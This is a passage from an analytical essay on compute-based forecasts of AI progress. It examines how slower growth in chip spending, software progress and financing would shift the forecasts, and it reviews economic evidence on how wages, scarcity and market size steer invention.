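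Growth of 1.5-fold a year is not an extreme assumption. Epoch AI estimates that newly sold computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which implies that the world's spending on AI chips grows about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). Once the largest training runs stop taking a larger share of the available chips, their budgets can grow only about that fast.

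The formula also shows that omitting a one-off loss matters much less than omitting a change in the growth rate. If a new law halved every laboratory's budget overnight and budgets then grew as fast as before, the loss would be 0.3 OOMs, or about three months of growth in the example. A rule that cost laboratories a tenth of their revenue would delay the milestone by around two weeks. Delaying it by a full year would require spending growth to fall from 3.2-fold to about 1.8-fold a year if software progress continued at the same rate, or to 2.3-fold if software progress slowed in proportion. A reader who worries that a forecast omits some driver can ask whether the driver could slow growth that much.

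Timing and distance matter as well. In the next table spending slows to 1.5-fold growth after two years instead of immediately.

| Distance to milestone | Trends continue | Slowdown after two years, software unaffected | Slowdown after two years, software slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 4 OOMs | 3.5 years | 4.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 8 OOMs | 7.1 years | 9.2 years | 12.3 years |

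The slowdown doesn't affect milestones reached before it starts, but it delays a milestone 8 orders of magnitude away by two to five years. The financing of data centres therefore matters for forecasts of AI in the late 2030s but not for forecasts of next year's AI.

The answer also depends on how fast software is improving, which is the least certain of the three rates. Epoch AI has published estimates of threefold a year, which the example uses, and tenfold a year, the best guess in its post on software progress. At tenfold, the basic wait falls to 2.4 years. An immediate slowdown in spending then adds only about seven months if software progress is unaffected, because software accounts for most of the progress, but two and a half years if software slows in proportion. A forecaster who expects fast software progress therefore has even more reason to find out what drives it.

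### Does software slow when compute does?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most explicit argument that an omission changes the forecast, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 when measured at a 50% success rate. Compute also grew at a steady rate over that period.

They use an idea production function like the one in GATE, with one change. The research input is $X$, the compute that laboratories use for experiments, in place of research spending. In such an equation the growth rate of software depends on $S^{-\phi}X^{\lambda}$, so software can grow at a constant rate only if this product stays constant. That requires

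$$g_S = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,g_X.$$

They then suppose that every 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage $\varepsilon$. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at the rate $g_C$, the time horizon $Y$ grows at

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right) g_C.$$

The factors multiplying $g_C$ are constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. The 7.2-year wait follows from the same relationship.

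The result depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to research. The equation leaves out human researchers and the AI systems that might replace them. The model therefore rules out, by assumption, a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that the assumption is contestable and that their model stops being accurate if such a process begins.

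They had some evidence for the other main assumption, the fixed value of $\varepsilon$. Within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the models share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. Across about 4 OOMs of training compute, the time horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the two families, and 95% after adjusting for developers not having trained the larger models with the best mix of size and data. But most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels. They describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

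The model's figures for future compute come from OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This delays the arrival of an AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer still. A version of the model with declining returns delays one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

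Whitfill and colleagues also tested the effect of including human researchers in the model. They gave labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33, based on estimates for OpenAI, and assumed that staff numbers would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They add that a company that buys fewer chips will probably hire fewer people, which would bring the reduction back to 50%.

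Their test does not cover a large increase in research labour from AI itself. The same estimates suggest how large that increase would have to be to make up for slower compute growth. With $\lambda/\phi$ at about 0.95, compute has a total weight of $1 + 0.95 \times 0.33$, or 1.31, because it goes into both training and experiments. Labour has a weight of $0.95 \times 0.67$, or 0.64. Replacing one OOM of lost compute growth therefore takes about two OOMs of extra growth in research labour. In the example above, where compute growth fell by 0.33 OOMs a year, research labour would have to grow more than sevenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

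No laboratory could hire at that rate, but AI might supply some of the extra labour. One AI Futures forecaster guesses that coding uplift is 2 today, with a five-month doubling time, which would bring it to about 6 in a year. Together with 1.6-fold growth in staff, that would increase coding labour about fivefold. But coding is only part of research, and the calculation assumes that extra labour can keep substituting for missing experiments, which many researchers doubt. AI labour would therefore probably reduce a slowdown in 2027 or 2028 but not eliminate it.

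*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason to expect software progress to follow compute. In its experiments, most of the measured efficiency gains came from methods that work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a new algorithm might be twice as good as the old one at $10^{15}$ FLOP and a thousand times as good at $10^{25}$. Researchers who can run only small experiments would see the twofold gain and might discard the method, so a lack of compute would keep them from finding good ideas as well as from using them. However, scarce chips might also push researchers to look for methods that need less compute, which would weaken the link between compute and software progress.

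In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing his 4-OOM gap between 20% and full automation takes about twelve years with human investment alone, but about five when AI automates part of the research and the wider economy. AI automation speeds up all three growth rates in the identity, so a forecast that left it out would overestimate this interval by about seven years. The wages and demand that other forecasters leave out could shift the date by a similar amount, but only if they changed the growth rates for most of the period.

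On present evidence, the answer for the example probably lies between 5.0 and 7.2 years. The lower figure assumes that software progress is independent of compute, although researchers need compute to run experiments. The higher figure assumes that software progress is strictly proportional to compute, which leaves out the contribution of human and AI researchers.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

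Compute-based AI forecasts go back decades. In 1988, Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000, and both chose the late 2020s. The AI Futures forecasters consider this a surprisingly good record. But the sample is small and includes only people whose predictions are still remembered, and Moravec's 30-year revision shows how much the forecast depends on how much compute one thinks the brain needs.

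Bio Anchors allows a more detailed check because Ajeya Cotra set out each input separately. Published accounts give two medians for it, 2050 and 2053. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that Cotra's best-guess model gave about a 46% probability of transformative AI by 2050, and that Cotra stated 2050 as her overall median. Davidson gives 2053, which is consistent with that 46%. Because 2053 is the model's output, it is the better figure for judging the model's inputs and for comparison with Davidson's 2043. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by August 2022.

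Cotra's guess about spending held up. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In Poleg's chart, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Her figure was therefore perhaps three times too high. At the rate effective compute actually grew, a threefold error in spending equals less than half a year of growth.

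Cotra and Davidson underestimated the growth of effective compute mainly because they underestimated software progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, compares their assumptions with Epoch AI's data. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold, partly because developers trained models for longer, which neither forecaster had allowed for. They expected software efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled each year. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the yearly gap in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Over five years, the whole gap exceeds two orders of magnitude.

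Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on software than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019, which found that the compute needed to match an early system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because she expected improvements to be easier on a narrow test than in general AI. Astral Codex Ten explains the miss by noting that the study measured an easy task. Later research measured much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Cotra also entered software growth as a single number, so the model's output could not reflect her uncertainty about it and gave the present consensus dates less than a 10% chance.

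Changing the spending assumption in Cotra's model greatly changes the forecast date. In 2022, 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, took part in a tournament that covered several of Cotra's inputs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and OpenAI had probably spent more than that on GPT-4 before the tournament ended. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about software, but this did not outweigh their pessimism about spending and chip prices. According to Hadshar, Cotra's model with their inputs gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which implies a median of around 2090, about 40 years later than Cotra's. Most of that difference comes from their spending forecasts, which were less accurate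 than Cotra's.

The AI Futures forecasters say Davidson's Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. His 2043 forecast is the median over many simulations with varied settings. With current data, the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which works similarly, gives 2034 with its median settings. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox that arrives at 2030.

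Only part of that change comes from faster growth. With the new growth rates alone, Crox's date moved from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from lowering his estimate of the compute that full automation requires from $10^{36}$ FLOP to roughly $10^{32}$. He based the lower estimate on his judgement that AI at the end of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This changed $G$, the distance, and data on chips or budgets could not have revealed it. It also makes the agreement with present opinion less impressive, since Crox used current impressions of AI to set one of the inputs.

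The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, has had the least time to be proved wrong. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared it with events and judged that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasters were assessing their own work, and they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute from the comparison. Extending a trend should also work well over a period as short as sixteen months.

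The forecasters said their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on the survey measure they had chosen. Their scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and concentrating on compute by mid-2026, which had not happened as far as they could tell. Both errors concern how people and governments respond to AI, and the forecasters had no trend line to extend for those responses.

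## Wages, scarce inputs and the direction of invention

All five forecasts leave out wages, the influence on the direction of invention that economists have studied most. Their theory is that people invent labour-saving machines when labour is expensive, but this happens only under certain conditions.

Suppose a software tool saves a company 100,000 hours of work a year and costs $2.4 million a year to build and run. If workers cost $20 an hour, the tool saves $2 million in wages, so the company loses $400,000 a year by using it. At $30 an hour, it saves $3 million, and the company gains $600,000. The tool is profitable at any wage above $24 an hour.

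If the tool already exists, a wage rise from $20 to $30 an hour only makes companies buy it, which economists call adoption. If nobody has designed the tool yet, an inventor has no reason to try at $20, because no customer would pay enough to cover the cost of building and running it. At $30, the tool would leave $600,000 a year for each customer to share with the inventor. Taking half of that from 50 customers would earn the inventor $15 million a year, which can justify a good deal of research.

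Salter's objection that a firm welcomes any saving, whatever the input, is true of this company too. It would be just as pleased to cut its electricity bill by $600,000 a year. But inventions save hours or kilowatt-hours, and the wage determines what an hour is worth. When the wage rises by 50%, each hour saved is worth 50% more, while the value of the electricity saved does not change. If two research projects looked equally good at the old wage, the labour-saving one now looks better. Salter's objection is still a useful warning that inventors also consider how hard each saving is to achieve, so they may ignore the most expensive input if another is much easier to save.

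### When scarcity discourages invention

Scarce labour has a second effect, which can work against the first. With fewer workers, fewer people will use a new tool, and high wages reduce the profits that firms could spend on it. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) worked out which effect is stronger. Scarcity encourages invention when better technology lowers the marginal product of labour (the extra output from one more worker) and discourages it when better technology raises that product.

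An example with invented numbers shows why. A farm has a fixed amount of land, and the value of its crop in millions of dollars is the square root of the number of workers. One invention is a fertiliser that raises output by 10% however many people work there, and the other is a set of machines that does the work of 100 people. The table gives the value of each invention to the farm before and after the farm loses many of its workers.

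| Workers on the farm | Value of the fertiliser | Value of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $2.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 225 | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |

The fertiliser makes each worker more productive, so it is worth less when there are fewer workers. The machines do the work of 100 extra workers, and extra workers are worth more when workers are scarce. After the workers leave, an inventor who sells to such farms should therefore switch from fertiliser to machines.

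In Acemoglu's main model a monopolist invents the technology and sells it to many firms. The monopolist chooses the level of technology $\theta$ that maximises

$$G(L,Z,\theta) - C(\theta),$$

where $L$ is labour, $Z$ is everything else used in production, $G$ measures what the technology helps to produce, and $C$ is the cost of inventing it. At the best level, a small further improvement adds exactly as much to $G$ as to $C$. With a single kind of technology, a change in the supply of labour shifts that level by

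$$\frac{d\theta}{dL} = \frac{G_{L\theta}}{C'' - G_{\theta\theta}}.$$

The denominator is positive because each further improvement costs more and adds less. The sign of the expression therefore depends on $G_{L\theta}$, the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labour. If that effect is negative, a fall in $L$ raises $\theta$.

Acemoglu points out that in most standard growth models, technology raises the marginal product of labour, so labour scarcity slows technological progress. Scarcity more readily speeds progress in models where machines take over tasks from people. He adds that the long-run rise in wages suggests technology has mostly helped workers, although past inventions can raise wages and the next one could still lower them. He thinks the effect on labour may differ between periods, and that the inventions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may have replaced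 labour more than later ones did.

His paper also distinguishes a change in technology from an advance. When firms in competitive markets choose their own methods and learn nothing from each other, each already uses the method that suits its costs. Expensive labour may lead American firms to mechanise, but the same machines would have reduced net output in a country with cheaper labour. Scarcity produces an advance only if firms start with less technology than would be best for the economy, for instance because an inventor charges a monopoly price or because firms learn from each other for free.

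### Farms that lost their workers

Economists can't easily measure the effect of wages on technology by comparing rich and poor places, because technology also affects wages. The best studies therefore use events that reduced the number of workers for reasons unrelated to technology.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies the Mississippi flood of 1927. Many Black labourers and sharecroppers left the flooded areas afterwards, partly because local white planters controlled the refugee camps and abused the people in them. The paper compares flooded counties with others in the same state, using 163 cotton-growing counties in four states. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in a fully flooded county relative to an unflooded one. By 1940 the value of farm equipment was about 80% higher, or 46% higher after adjusting for geography.

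The gap in equipment opened during the 1930s and kept growing. If farmers had only been replacing machines destroyed in the flood with better ones, the gap would have jumped early and then faded. Counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood in 1927, showed no similar change. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was probably too small to prompt new inventions, so their study is evidence about adoption. Landowners didn't seem to gain from the change, since they had tried to keep their workers from leaving and the value of their land did not jump after the flood.

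In December 1964 the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexicans to do seasonal work on American farms. The aim was to raise the pay of American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected records of how many Mexican workers each state had used. Six states, including California and Texas, had relied on them for more than a fifth of their seasonal labour. After 1964 farm wages in these states rose no faster than elsewhere, and domestic workers did not take the vacant jobs in any detectable number.

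Machines explain part of this. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers had bought one. Californian growers adopted them rapidly when the Mexican workers left, while adoption in Ohio, where the programme had hardly mattered, did not jump. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or cucumbers, and production of these crops in the affected states fell and stayed lower.

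San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether the same event also led to new inventions. He searched the text of American harvesting and mowing patents for the names of 16 crops. Foreign workers had made up between 2% (tobacco) and 55% (lettuce) of seasonal labour, and San compared patenting before and after 1965 across these crops. Patents rose by 3.3% for each extra percentage point of foreign workers. A crop whose share of foreign workers was one standard deviation (16 points) higher gained about three more patents a year, compared with an average of four before 1965. The effect peaked within three or four years and lasted for at least 15.

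The response began almost at once, so San suspects that inventors already had some designs nearly ready. It also lasted, which suggests that they went on to develop new ones. The effect was stronger for tasks that needed more labour, as Acemoglu's theory predicts if inventions for those tasks tend to replace workers. But San's data covered only 16 crops, and a patent doesn't always lead to a usable machine. Lettuce was the most exposed crop, but its production fell because growers had no machine to use. Comparing crops also can't show whether total invention rose, because some inventors may have moved from tobacco to lettuce.

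San finds that farm values fell in the more exposed counties despite the new inventions, and neither study supports the idea that scarcity made farmers better off.

### Wages and automation patents

The most direct evidence on how wages affect invention across manufacturing comes from Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*. They searched European patents for words such as "robot" and "numerical control" to find the categories of machinery that replace workers, and counted patents in those categories worldwide. The 3,236 firms in their sample filed more than half of the world's internationally protected automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011.

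These firms mostly make equipment for other manufacturers, so the wages that should matter are those their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues estimated those wages for each firm from labour costs in 41 countries, weighting each country by how much the firm had patented there before 1995. One German machine maker might sell mostly to France and another mostly to the United States. If French wages rise, the first has more reason to invent labour-saving machines. The study compares firms from the same country, which removes the effects of conditions they share at home, such as a German tax reform.

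A 1% rise in the wages of customers' low-skilled workers led firms to file between 2% and 5% more automation patents two years later. Their other machinery patents changed little, so a general boom is unlikely to explain the result. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 increased the supply of labour and lowered its cost, foreign firms that sold more to Germany reduced their automation patenting.

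Knowledge spreading between inventors adds to their initial response to a change in wages. In a simulation by Hémous and colleagues, a permanent 10% fall in the pay gap between high- and low-skilled workers raised automation's share of machinery patents by 4.3 percentage points. Less than half of that rise came directly from the change in pay, and most of the rest came from inventors building on each other's additional inventions. They warn that this is not a prediction, because the new machines would in turn change wages.

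Higher pay for skilled workers had the reverse effect, about equally strong, probably because automated machinery needs skilled people to design, program and maintain it, and so costs more to use when their pay is higher. AI can do some of the work of highly paid people, but the patent study provides little evidence on whether high pay for programmers leads to AI that programs. A naive reading would even suggest the opposite. According to the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, the researchers want further work on this question.

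Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used ageing to study the supply of workers, and found that countries with faster-ageing populations installed more robots and filed more patents on robotics and numerically controlled machines. Hémous and colleagues combined this finding with their own results on wages to make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that a 1% rise in the relative pay of manual workers goes with about 3.9% more robot adoption and 1.5% more innovation. Ageing can affect demand and saving as well as wages, and comparisons between countries are harder to interpret than comparisons between firms in the same country.

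### Energy and cotton

The same mechanism should apply to inputs other than labour. David Popp found in 2002 that higher energy prices shift invention towards energy-saving technology, and that the estimate is reliable only if it accounts for what inventors already know. A later study of the car industry, which Hémous and colleagues used as a model for their own, found that higher fuel prices led firms to patent more clean and less dirty technology. A 1% change in fuel prices changed patenting by 0.5% to 3%.

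Walker Hanlon studied a more surprising case, the cotton shortage during the American Civil War. The war cut off much of the cotton that British mills had imported from the southern states, and the mills turned to Indian cotton. According to San's summary, inventors responded with technology that made Indian cotton, which mills could still buy, more productive, rather than with ways to use less American cotton. This fits the market size effect in Acemoglu's theory.

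Together, these studies are strong evidence that prices and scarcity affect what people invent. They mostly compare crops, firms or technologies with each other, so they measure the direction of invention better than its overall speed, which is what compute-centric forecasts mainly predict.

### Why AI learned to program early

AI systems took over a large part of programming before comparable shares of most other professional work. One possible explanation is that programmers are highly paid. Another is that programming was technically easy to automate. Programmers have published huge amounts of code that a system can learn from, and a computer can check in seconds whether a program runs and passes its tests, so a laboratory can train a system on millions of attempts without paying people to grade them.

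Wages alone do not explain the order in which AI has taken on tasks. American surgeons earn more than programmers, but AI has not taken over surgery. Translators earn less than programmers, yet machine translation was in wide use years before AI could write useful code. Computers beat the best human players at chess in the 1990s, although almost nobody earns a living from chess. Some tasks are also easier to automate than others. Translation offers plenty of examples to learn from, and a chess program can tell immediately who has won.

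A simple calculation also suggests that pay alone should have a modest effect on timing. Suppose the cost of doing an hour's work with AI falls by a factor of $k$ every year, and that the work is equally hard for AI in two occupations. If the occupations pay $w_1$ and $w_2$ an hour, AI becomes cheaper than people in the better-paid one first, by a lead of

$$t = \frac{\log(w_1/w_2)}{\log k} \text{ years}.$$

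If costs fall tenfold a year, a task paying $80 would be automated about seven months before an equally difficult one paying $20. If they fall threefold, the gap would be about 15 months. Wages in most occupations differ by less than a factor of ten, but some tasks may need thousands of times more compute than others. Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times more training compute than automating a fifth of them. Unless pay also changes where laboratories direct their research, difficulty will matter much more than pay for the order of automation.

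Laboratories choose where to direct their research, and the supply of training data depends partly on those choices. A company will pay lawyers to write legal problems and mark the answers, much as automated tests check code, if the work it hopes to automate is valuable enough. One way to rank occupations is to divide the yearly wages that AI could save by the cost of building the data and tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI could save $200 billion a year in programming wages with data and tests that cost $1 billion, and $100 billion a year in legal wages with data and tests that cost $5 billion. Each dollar spent would then save $200 a year in programming and $20 in law. Legal pay would have to rise more than tenfold to reverse the order. A method that made legal data and tests as cheap as those for code would raise law's figure to $100, half of programming's, without any change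 in pay.

AI laboratories have another reason to start with programming, because they employ programmers themselves. A tool that writes code speeds up their own research even if they never sell it. This is a direct form of induced innovation, since the inventor is also the firm that is short of labour. The order of automation can also affect a forecast. If laboratories had put the same effort into accounting first, AI would have started to speed up AI research later. GATE cannot represent that difference because it fixes the order.

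The tasks that laboratories choose to automate also affect trend lines. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, where laboratories have had the best data and perhaps the strongest motive. A forecaster who extends that trend to law or medicine assumes that laboratories will find it as worthwhile, and as easy, to train AI for that work. A forecast of the Automated Coder doesn't need this assumption, because it is about programming.

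The evidence suggests that AI could program early mainly because code is easy to check and data is plentiful, while pay influenced how much money and effort followed. Nobody can cleanly separate these effects, because programming is well paid as well as easy to check and rich in data. AI progress in well-paid work that is hard to check, such as management, and in badly paid work that is easy to check will be a better test.

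AI may also affect wages. San suggests that AI which replaces workers will make labour more plentiful, weakening the incentive to develop more AI. If the patent estimates for low-skilled manufacturing workers applied to AI, a 10% fall in wages would reduce automation patents by roughly 20 to 40%. The effect is probably smaller for AI. If AI's costs fall tenfold a year, a 10% fall in wages adds less than three weeks to the time AI takes to become cheaper than a worker. The tasks that still need people may also become more valuable to automate, as in GATE.

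### Scarce chips and compute-saving algorithms

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Many commentators argue that the shortage pushed Chinese laboratories to invent algorithms that need less compute. Their usual example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections between chips to comply with the American rules.

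DeepSeek's engineers saved compute by using a network that activates only some of its parts for each piece of text, doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, and reserving part of each chip for managing the traffic between chips. The last looks like a direct response to the slow connections. But researchers elsewhere had already published versions of the first two, and American laboratories had good reasons to use them as well, so it is hard to know how much of the work DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

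Acemoglu's condition applies to chips as it does to workers. Scarce compute should spur better algorithms only if those algorithms lower the value of an additional chip. Let $C$ be physical compute, $S$ the efficiency of the algorithms and $E = S \times C$ effective compute, and let $V(E)$ be what the resulting system is worth to the laboratory. The effect of better algorithms on the value of extra compute is

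$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial C\,\partial S} = V'(E) + E\,V''(E).$$

If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same value, this expression is zero and scarcity does not change the incentive to improve algorithms. If each tenfold increase adds more value than the one before, the expression is positive and a laboratory with fewer chips has less to gain from better algorithms. Scarcity increases the incentive only if each tenfold increase adds less value than the one before.

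That last case fits a laboratory that is trying to match a rival's existing system and would gain little from going beyond it. It needs a fixed amount of effective compute, so if it has half as many chips, its algorithms must be twice as efficient. For a leading laboratory that hopes to earn far more from a much better system, however, a more efficient algorithm is worth more when it can run on more chips. Export controls may therefore have increased the incentive for Chinese laboratories to save compute, even if a worldwide shortage would not increase it for leading laboratories.

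Scarcity should also affect which algorithms researchers look for. Methods whose benefit grows with scale, such as the transformer, make extra compute more valuable, so a laboratory with few chips has less reason to develop them. By contrast, DeepSeek's work on data traffic between chips resembles the British response to the cotton shortage, since its engineers found ways to get more out of the chips they could buy.

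An incentive does not help much if researchers lack the means to act on it. Models in which software progress slows when compute does, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues, describe this constraint. A laboratory with fewer chips may want better algorithms more but find fewer of them, because it can run fewer experiments. The Chinese case does not contradict these models. DeepSeek could draw on published research by laboratories with many more chips, so its progress did not depend only on its own experiments. One laboratory's gain in efficiency may also be a single step, like the Californian growers' purchase of harvesters already on sale, after which progress returns to its earlier rate or a slower one.

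The earlier example of a milestone 4 OOMs away shows how much that difference matters. Slower spending lengthened the wait from 3.5 years to 5.0, or to 7.2 if software progress slowed too. If the shortage also led researchers to a one-off threefold gain in efficiency, which is a generous assumption, the waits would fall to 4.4 and 6.3 years. That saves seven to ten months, but both waits are still well above the original 3.5 years.

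To cancel the slowdown completely, scarcity would have to permanently raise software efficiency growth from threefold to about 6.4-fold a year. Nothing in the evidence from farms, machinery or energy suggests that a shortage could do this while also reducing the experiments the research depends on. A forecaster who expects chips to become scarcer could reasonably add a one-off efficiency gain of up to threefold, but should not assume that software will make up for the missing compute.

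## Market demand and the money for compute

Acemoglu's theory includes two forces, scarcity and market size. Market size probably matters more than wages for compute-centric forecasts, because customers, and investors who expect customers, pay for the chips.

### Larger markets and new drugs

Economists can't measure the effect of market size by comparing sales with inventions, because a good invention creates its own sales. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found a way round this in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). People use different medicines at different ages, and drug companies had no influence on how many Americans were born in the baby boom. For each of 33 categories of drug, Acemoglu and Linn calculated a potential market in year $t$:

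$$M_{ct} = \sum_a u_{ca}\, i_{at}.$$

Here $u_{ca}$ is the share of income that people in age group $a$ spend on drugs in category $c$, and $i_{at}$ is that age group's total income. They held $u_{ca}$ fixed over time, so $M_{ct}$ changed only when the population or its income changed. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs for middle-aged people grew relative to the market for drugs for young people.

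Drug companies responded to demand. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs and 4 to 6% more drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold before.

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied how vaccine research responded to changes in American policy. In 1986 Congress set up a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying for flu vaccines. Each policy made some vaccines more profitable and did not affect others. Companies then ran about two and a half times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases, compared with the others. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led them to spend about 6 cents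 more on research.

Finkelstein found no similar rise in earlier-stage work, such as preclinical trials. The companies seem to have developed vaccines based on existing science. If AI works the same way, a growing market will do more to scale up known methods than to produce new ones.

*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois et al., 2015) later found a much weaker response. It estimated that a 1% larger expected market brings only 0.23% more new drugs, or roughly one new drug for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. Taken literally, this means that doubling a market yields 17% more drugs, whereas an elasticity of 4 would yield an implausible sixteen times as many. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate describes small, foreseeable shifts between categories of drug and should not be applied to changes as large as those in AI. The estimate by Dubois and colleagues is a safer guide to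 large changes, though drug research also depends on biological discoveries that provide something worth testing.

In *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979), David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg disputed several earlier surveys that had concluded demand was the main cause of successful innovations. One survey, by Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis, covered 567 innovations and traced about three quarters to market demand or to needs in production. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that the surveys had used "demand" too loosely for anyone to test the claim. Every successful product meets some need, so finding a need behind each success doesn't show that demand caused it. To an economist, demand means how much people will buy at each price, so a rise in sales because an invention made the product cheaper reflects a change in supply rather than demand.

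This criticism applies to much of the discussion of AI, but largely not to the studies of drugs and vaccines, which identify a change in the market that inventors did not cause. People often cite ChatGPT's popularity as evidence of demand, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing. Rising revenue is better evidence that people value AI, but it also results from better models, so it cannot be used to measure how much invention a larger market alone would cause.

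### From revenue to chips and back

Capability and demand are hard to separate in AI partly because each increases the other. Better models bring in revenue, revenue and outside finance pay for chips, and the chips are used to build better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the revenue part of this loop. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These totals are somewhat overstated because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

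The loop continues only if revenue grows about as fast as spending. Suppose a laboratory earns 100 and spends 200, with investors covering the difference, and its spending then triples every year. The table shows the laboratory's position two years later.

| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue | Spending | Spending ÷ revenue | Gap for investors to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 225 | 1,800 | 8 | 1,575 |
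| 3× | 900 | 1,800 | 2 | 900 |
| 4× | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1.1 | 200 |

In the first row, the ratio of spending to revenue doubles every year. If investors refuse to go beyond a ratio of 4, the laboratory reaches the limit after one year, and from then on its spending can grow only as fast as its revenue, 1.5-fold a year. Outside finance therefore allows one year of faster growth. In the earlier example, a slowdown to 1.5-fold growth in spending delayed the milestone by at least a year and a half.

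Anthropic has recently been closer to the bottom row. Epoch AI reports that in December 2025 the company's own "optimistic" projections showed a loss of $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which means it was spending about 2.2 times its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue passed $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). It reportedly spent around $6 billion on compute that quarter and reported its first profit. OpenAI's loss, by contrast, grew faster than its revenue. OpenAI also cut the prices of two recent models after corporate customers moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese ones. Such competition weakens the loop even while models improve, because customers keep more of the benefit.

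Laboratories also have to order compute before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. If they order too much, the cost reduces their margins. If they order too little, customers hit usage limits and may leave, which was Anthropic's problem in April.

### How investors pay before customers do

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure project in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion. Investors lent nearly the full $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

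Most of the money went into chips. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's AI chips (called TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using Anthropic's payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. Google gives similar support to about $15 billion of loans for five data centres.

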